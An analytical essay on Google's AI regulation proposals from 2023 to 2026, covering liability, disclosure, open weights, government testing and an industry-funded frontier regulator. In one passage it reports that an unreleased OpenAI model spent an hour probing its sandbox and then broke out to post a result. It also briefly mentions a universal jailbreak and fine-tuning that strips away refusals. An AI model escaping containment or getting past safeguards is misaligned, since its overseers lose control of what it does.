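The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sided with Google. It complained that licensing treats new tools as "guilty until proven innocent" and delays their benefits, as quoted in its *Google comes out against a ‘Department of A.I.’*. Other sceptics of licensing worried that it would protect established companies and burden open-source developers. On that view, Google was arguing against a system that might have protected it, although in 2023 it was also trying to catch up with OpenAI.

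One weakness of Google's model is that NIST can't enforce anything without new powers from Congress, as the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* pointed out. In March 2024, NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* cited Google's proposal but warned that not every sector regulator had enough expertise in AI. It also quoted Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who wrote that many agencies lack the authority to demand code and models or the technical ability to audit them.

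General-purpose models are the hardest case for regulation by sector. The same chatbot might compare mortgages, explain a blood test and find a flaw in a company's software. Bank and health regulators can claim some authority over the first two tasks, but no sector regulator is responsible for the model's hacking abilities. NTIA expected the country to need both sector regulators and a body that works across sectors, whose role might go beyond giving advice.

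Google has since moved towards that view. In 2026 it accepted that frontier models need a specialised body, though it still wanted existing law to govern everyday AI applications. OpenAI had moved in the opposite direction by March 2025, from favouring licences to favouring a voluntary partnership.

The hub-and-spoke model also depends on strong sector regulators, which are its spokes. On 26 September 2025 OSTP published another request for information, about federal rules that hinder AI. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a research group generally sceptical of regulation, was one of the respondents. It is unclear whether Google responded.

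Critics of deregulation object to the premise of such a request, because a rule can hinder AI by doing what Congress intended. Lenders must give people reasons when they deny them credit, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has said that this duty covers decisions made with algorithms. The rule hinders a bank that wants to use a model it can't explain, but it may be the only reason an applicant discovers that the bank recorded their income wrongly. If agencies repeal rules like this one because they hinder AI, Google can't rely on existing law to protect people from AI applications.

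### Who pays when a system fails

Google proposed that the actor with the most control over a step in an AI system's life should bear responsibility, and any liability, for that step. The developer builds the model, and the deployer uses it in a product or service. Google argued that a developer often can't see what a deployer does with its model, and that the deployer is usually better placed to understand the risks and monitor the results. Google also proposed that the developer should supply whatever documentation the deployer needs to comply with the law.

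It is widely accepted that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, and several groups told NTIA so in 2023. At the time, Google asked policymakers to clarify who is liable for misuse. By 2025 it argued that developers should not be liable for it.

Suppose a hospital buys a model that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The developer instructs the hospital to have a nurse review every case in which the model is less than 90% confident. A technician enters 9% by mistake, so nurses review hardly any cases, and a man having a heart attack waits four hours. Under Google's rule, the hospital would be responsible. That seems mostly right, because the hospital chose the setting and could have checked it, and its staff could see the queue.

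But the developer could have made the software reject such a low number, perhaps in an afternoon. If the party with the most control pays for everything, a developer with 40% of the control pays nothing and has little reason to add the check. Courts in most American states can divide damages by fault, so a jury might assign 80% to the hospital and 20% to the developer. Google could say that designing the settings was a separate step and that the developer is responsible for it. But Google doesn't explain how to divide a loss that two steps caused together.

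Now suppose the hospital sets everything correctly, but errors in the training data make the model miss a rare emergency that affects one patient in 20,000. If the hospital tests the model on 2,000 past cases, it has only about a 10% chance of including such a patient. Even then, it would probably take the miss for an ordinary mistake. A developer that tests a million cases should expect about 50 such patients and could notice what they have in common.

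Google's rule makes the developer responsible here because it controlled the training and most of the testing, but the patient still has to prove the developer was at fault. NTIA noted that people harmed by AI may be unable to show that a system caused the harm, or even recognise that it did. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, had told the agency that a plaintiff may not know whether anyone used AI in a decision. A patient who can't find the error in the training data will probably sue the hospital.

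The hospital may then be unable to recover the money, because software contracts often limit what the supplier has to pay. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed a law to stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. Google doesn't discuss terms that limit liability. Without some limit on these terms, a large developer could use a contract to avoid the responsibility it would have under Google's rule.

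Google is firmest about misuse, saying that developers should not bear responsibility for misuse "by customers or end users". American product liability law, however, often expects manufacturers to guard against misuse they can foresee. A carmaker isn't liable for a robbery just because the robbers escaped in one of its cars, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers has more control over how its product is used. It can refuse a request for malware, look for suspicious patterns and close the account. If control determines responsibility, the company should be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, even though the user is the main culprit. The argument for an exemption is stronger when people download a model and run it where the developer can't see them.

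Google accepts some duties of this kind in its white paper. It wants federal law to require chatbots to pause and show crisis resources when a user raises suicide or self-harm. For children, it wants rules against romantic content and game-like rewards that encourage unhealthy use. Google doesn't say who should be liable if these protections fail. Google is both the developer and deployer of its Gemini app, so it couldn't blame another company for failures there.

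### What developers should disclose

An injured patient needs information about the model, but Google wants to limit how much the law can make developers reveal. It opposes mandatory disclosures that would expose trade secrets, help competitors copy a product, or show attackers how to get around a model's protections. It prefers model cards and longer technical reports, which it says are already an industry norm. A model card is a short document that describes what a model does and how it performed in tests.

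The security concern is real, because if a developer publishes the exact wording that defeats its filter, people will use it before the developer can fix the problem. The concern is much weaker for a summary of the training data or the error rate for patients over 80. Google says broad disclosure rules bring "little public benefit", but it offers no evidence for this and doesn't say which European requirements go too far.

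A norm also lets the developer decide when to publish. On 25 March 2025, twelve days after filing its submission, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Google published the card about three weeks later, and critics complained that it contained little information about safety testing. The company defended the delay by saying that the release was experimental, but the public could already use the model.

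Developers can also disclose different things to different people. In 2023 Google told NTIA that there are trade-offs between transparency and security, but that regulators and other expert reviewers should get additional technical information where appropriate. NTIA also thought some disclosures could be confidential, such as information for the government about large training runs. A regulator could then examine a dangerous weakness without making it public. In 2026 Google applied this approach to audits of frontier developers, asking that the final reports go only to the new regulatory body and that companies have a chance to address the findings first.

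Confidential audit reports are of little use to outsiders, since researchers can't check the results and a hospital choosing between two models can't compare their audits. A patient's lawyer might get the documents through a lawsuit, where a judge can order both sides to keep trade secrets confidential, but the lawyer first needs enough evidence to bring a case. Twenty-three state and territorial attorneys general told NTIA that disclosing the key elements of high-risk systems would help people decide which systems are fair. A public summary of each audit that left out details an attacker could use would meet some of that need, but Google doesn't propose one.

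Google has become more willing to accept mandates for labelling AI-generated content. In 2025 it wanted the government to support voluntary standards, including its own SynthID, which embeds a hidden watermark in content, and C2PA, a shared format for recording where a file came from. It warned that determined people could remove them. Google now wants Congress to require tamper-resistant watermarks and provenance records for generative AI services. Complying would cost Google less than rivals that haven't built such tools. Google still warns against relying on visible labels, because people may assume that anything without one is real.

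## Testing, release and oversight of frontier models

In March 2024 Google told NTIA that developers should generally not publish the trained parameters of some future models. A year later it asked the federal government to offer developers voluntary tests. In June 2026 it proposed a regulator for frontier developers that the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise.

### When to publish a model's weights

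Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights, or trained parameters, can run it without its developer. Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) argues that models are not simply open or closed, and describes five levels of access:

| Level | What outsiders get | Google's example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Google DeepMind's Gopher |
| API access | Answers from a model on the developer's servers | Gemini Ultra 1.0 |
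| Restricted weights | Weights, for vetted researchers or developers | Meta's first release of OPT |
| Full weights | Weights for anyone, but not all the code | Meta's Llama 2, Google's Gemma |
| Fully open | Weights, code and sometimes training data | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

A developer loses the most control over a model when anyone can download its weights. If people instead send requests through the developer's application programming interface (API), the developer can filter the answers, close an account or fix a fault for everyone at once. It can do none of this after publishing the weights, and other websites can go on sharing them even after one deletes its copy. Users can also fine-tune the model, training it further on their own examples, until it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

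A mistake at release is therefore permanent, and it may not show at first, because later improvements might make a model unsafe even if it was safe when published. Google cited a 2023 paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues on ways to improve a finished model, such as better prompts or access to tools. Most of the methods it surveyed improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

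Google still thought the benefits of many open models outweighed the risks. It asked NTIA to judge those risks against what people could already find in reference books or with a search engine. Before releasing Gemma, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop, Google fine-tuned the models to behave as badly as possible to see how dangerous they could become, and found nothing of concern.

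For some future models, however, Google wanted a "strong presumption" against publishing weights because it was worried about skills such as deception, self-replication and hacking. This would be weaker than a ban, since a developer could overcome the presumption with good evidence. Google suggested that developers might first offer their most capable models through an API for "an extended period of time without major safety incidents". It didn't say how long the period should be or what would count as a major incident.

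An API period would show how people try to misuse a model, but it is an imperfect test of open release. If a year passes without an incident, the developer's filters may be the reason, and they no longer apply once someone downloads the weights. The developer would also need to find out how the model would have answered the blocked requests.

The presumption would have been a small burden for Google, which already kept its strongest models closed, and a larger one for Meta, which was giving away the weights of its best models at the time. But the argument from irreversibility is good regardless of who makes it.

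Google wanted the limits to depend on what a model can do rather than how much compute was used to train it. A small specialised model can be more dangerous in its own field than a large general one. In a footnote, Google warned the Commerce Department against restricting releases based on compute before better definitions existed, though it accepted compute as a possible supplement. One practical advantage of compute is that developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. They can test a model's abilities only once it exists, and the tests may miss something.

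The comment also applies an early version of Google's liability rule to open models, usually placing responsibility on whoever is closest to a product's end use. This works well enough if a bank downloads a model and builds a product with it. But if an anonymous person downloads the model, removes its safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital, the party closest to the end use is a criminal whom the hospital may never identify. The developer's last chance to prevent the attack was before it published the weights. Google wanted frameworks to ensure that developers of open models follow good safety practices, but it didn't say whether a developer that ignored them should pay for the damage.

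NTIA concluded in July 2024 that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

### Voluntary tests and "test once, run everywhere"

In its 2025 submission, Google concentrated on testing. It wanted the government to be able to evaluate frontier models in areas where officials have unusual expertise, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A company can discover that its model explains one step in making a pathogen, but officials with classified information may know better whether that is the step where people usually fail. The submission does not discuss open-weight release. The closest it comes is a request for research on "tamper-proofing", which could include safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

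Google asked the Commerce Department and NIST to create voluntary evaluations, write security guidelines, research safety benchmarks and help private evaluators get started. Under this proposal, developers could decline the tests, and Google proposed no penalty for releasing a model that did badly on them.

Google also wanted an international norm of "home government" testing, with the slogan "test once, run everywhere". A developer would work with its own government on narrow, rigorous security tests, and other countries would accept the results instead of running their own. The norm would save time and limit how many governments need deep access to an unreleased model, since the weights could leak from any government with that access.

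*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) points out that many foreign drug regulators depend heavily on the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration. But the FDA can refuse to approve a drug and publishes much of its reasoning. A foreign government would have less reason to trust a voluntary test with classified results, especially as the United States wants its AI companies to sell abroad. The testers may also know little about the foreign country's power grid or how the model behaves in its language.

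A second test can also find something the first one missed. Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and found a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting past the model's safeguards in general (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). If the US government alone had tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI might have learned of the flaw later, or from an attacker.

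Google limited the idea to "aligned countries". Without that limit, the United States would have to accept the Chinese government's tests of Chinese models. Even allies may now hesitate, because in June 2026 the US government blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models. After that, another government might reasonably want its own experts to examine a system that its banks and hospitals depend on.

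The Action Plan of July 2025 was close to Google's position on evaluation. It gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, a leading role in testing frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. It also called for CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. The plan supported open weights much more strongly than Google had in 2024. It encouraged developers to release open models but left the decision to them, and it included no presumption against releasing dangerous ones.

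### A regulator paid for by the industry

By mid-2026 the administration was more worried. In April Anthropic had judged its most capable model, Mythos, too dangerous for general release, mainly because of its hacking abilities. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create a mandatory licence.

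Google published its white paper three weeks later. Google supports early government access of this kind but also proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO). Frontier developers would fund it, and a federal agency such as the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department would oversee it. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, but Google doesn't specify how many of each. As a private body, the FARO could pay market salaries to attract AI specialists. Its staff could have security clearances.

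Google compares the FARO to several existing organisations. The best comparison is probably the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes mandatory standards for the power grid and can fine companies that break them, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission, is also a fair comparison. The American Medical Association is a strange choice, because many doctors never join it and state boards, rather than the association, license them.

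A company would become a member of the FARO once it had developed a frontier model. It would publish a safety framework setting out risk levels and the precautions for each, how it protects unreleased weights, how it would respond to a serious incident, and who in the company is in charge. Before releasing a "materially new" frontier model, it would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework and tested the model properly. Independent auditors would check its compliance each year and report confidentially.

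These first audits would be procedural, checking whether a company did what it promised. Suppose a framework says that five biologists will spend two days trying to get dangerous advice out of each new model. A procedural auditor would confirm that the five biologists took part and that someone recorded the results, while a substantive auditor would judge whether five people could find the danger in two days. With procedural audits alone, a company with a lax framework can easily pass while a company with a stricter one fails. Google wants substantive audits later, after the FARO has adopted technical standards.

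Legislators have already drawn the same distinction. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that auditors under Illinois's SB 315 check whether a company follows its own framework. The congressional bill that Transformer prefers would also have auditors judge whether the company's measures are adequate against catastrophic risks, but under the text Transformer reviewed, the company would not have to follow their advice.

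It is hard to tell how much of Google's plan would be binding. The white paper says that bodies like the FARO "write and enforce binding rules on their members", and that the FARO should be able to enforce safety measures. But it says that labs "could" hire auditors in the near term, and that they "could" have to submit to substantive audits only in the longer term. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) calls the audits voluntary. Google names no penalty for a false attestation and doesn't say whether the FARO could stop a release. It is also unclear what would happen to a company that refused to join.

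### Who would have to join

Google would initially define a frontier model as one whose training took at least 10^26 operations, a figure it borrows from other regulations. It calls this a placeholder and wants NIST or the FARO to replace it promptly with a capability test. The test would assess whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with CBRN weapons.

A model trained with 5×10^25 operations is at half the initial threshold. Even if it materially helps people carry out cyberattacks, its developer would not be subject to the FARO until the capability test took effect. The figures Google cited in 2024 suggest that the gap could be larger. An improvement worth a fivefold increase in compute would make this model perform like one trained with 2.5×10^26 operations, well over the threshold, while adding little to its operation count. The interim threshold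 would also cover a model trained with 2×10^26 operations even if it were useless for cyberattacks.

A capability test also poses a problem, because someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether its developer belongs in the FARO, and a start-up might not volunteer. One solution would be to require the test for models above a low compute threshold, perhaps 10^25, and base membership on the result. That would fit Google's 2024 view that compute could supplement capability.

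### Whether the FARO is a "regulatory checkpoint"

In 2025 Google said that governments "should generally not impose regulatory checkpoints on the development of underlying AI models". The sentence comes from a passage about foreign rules that hurt American companies, but it states a general principle.

If the European Union had proposed the same body in 2025, Google would probably have called it a checkpoint. Google objected that year to checks on development, yet it wants the FARO to keep standards for "building" advanced systems, and the frameworks would cover the security of weights that a company has not released. Google can answer that the FARO would check models before release rather than during development, and the attestation fits that defence.

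Google still objects to repeated testing abroad. It wants reciprocity agreements under which other countries would automatically accept the FARO's verification of a model. This resembles the earlier proposal for home-government testing, except that an industry-funded body would verify the models, and foreign governments might trust it less than they would trust federal scientists.

### Hassabis's stronger version

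Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, published his own proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026, less than three weeks after the white paper. He also wants an industry-funded body under federal supervision, modelled on FINRA, but he would give it more to do. The body would define frontier models by benchmarks from the start and update its tests often, perhaps every quarter. It would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test the models itself, eventually with questions that developers had not seen. The white paper relies more on companies' attestations and outside auditors.

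At first, developers would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the situation became serious enough, which would be a checkpoint on development. Federal supervision would matter because competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law.

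Hassabis's rules could cover frontier models from any country, open or closed, and he wants open-source representatives on the board. The white paper doesn't discuss open weights, so on this point he is closer to Google's 2024 comment. The rules would be difficult to enforce on open models. The government could stop a Chinese company from selling a model to American businesses, but it would have trouble stopping an American from downloading the weights from a foreign website. If the body found a serious flaw after release, the developer of an open model could publish a corrected version but couldn't recall the old one.

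Hassabis's plan is still milder than that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release.

### Capture, secrecy and missing harms

Critics of both plans worry that the companies would control their own regulator. FINRA's record partly supports this concern. Kahn reports that a former FINRA head of enforcement thought its fines were too low, and that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, although the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to deserve the label.

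A FARO might be easier to capture than FINRA, which has thousands of member firms. If six AI companies funded a FARO equally, each would provide about 17% of its budget. The companies would also employ many of the people qualified to work at the FARO. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, told Kahn that he understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted independent audits and a precise plan for making the system mandatory.

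Walker answers that the body would be independent, federally overseen and "a nimble way to keep people safe without impacting progress". But Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that since the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the president. An agency with a veto over the FARO could therefore use that veto to favour a company the president liked.

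Gadinis prefers the accountants' solution to this problem. In 2001 the international board that writes accounting standards separated itself from the industry that paid for it. Its members work full-time, have given up their ties to firms and draw their salaries from a foundation. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but has no other power over it. Google could adopt most of this without giving up industry funding, but it would have to remove the industry representatives from its board.

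Even if audit reports go only to the FARO, a board member from one laboratory might read about the weaknesses of another. The FARO would need strict rules about who can see the reports, but Google doesn't propose any, and Walker's post doesn't mention confidentiality.

The capability standard covers only cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. Walker would adapt existing laws to address other harms, such as those to children. This approach leaves out some dangers that are neither on the list nor everyday consumer harms. In 2024, Google named deception, manipulation and self-replication among the extreme risks of future models. Hassabis would test for signs of deception and for attempts to get around safeguards, but the white paper doesn't count either as a reason to treat a model as frontier.

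Some of these dangers also arise before release, too early for an attestation at release to prevent them. In July 2026 OpenAI described an unreleased model that it had confined to a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and instructed to post a result on GitHub. According to Kahn, the model spent an hour looking for weaknesses in the sandbox, then broke out and posted the result.

### The administration's response

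Within days of Hassabis's essay, news broke that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and that the new body would report to the SEC. Companies wanted more predictable treatment. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had significantly changed one of its models at the government's request. Both companies complained that the government's demands were excessive.

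The choice of the SEC may have been practical. Kahn says it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies, but overlooks the energy commission's similar authority over the electricity body on Google's list. Neither agency's law was written for AI, so a FARO with power over every frontier developer would probably need an act of Congress, whichever agency supervised it.

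Hassabis told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted the body operating before the end of the year. The administration drafted an executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the effort stalled. In September, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

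The administration has instead extended its voluntary approach. It finalised the testing framework under the June order, as CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Developers may still feel pressure to take the tests. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) calls the framework a "checkpoint" and says banks could treat it as a seal of inspection. If banks did so, a developer that skipped the tests might lose customers.

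On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Google signed the accord, along with Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord is not binding, but *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on 3 December the companies accepted deadlines for four of its main goals. They have until the end of December to hire external safety auditors. Without a common standard to audit against, those auditors may be able to do little more than the procedural checks Google proposed in June.
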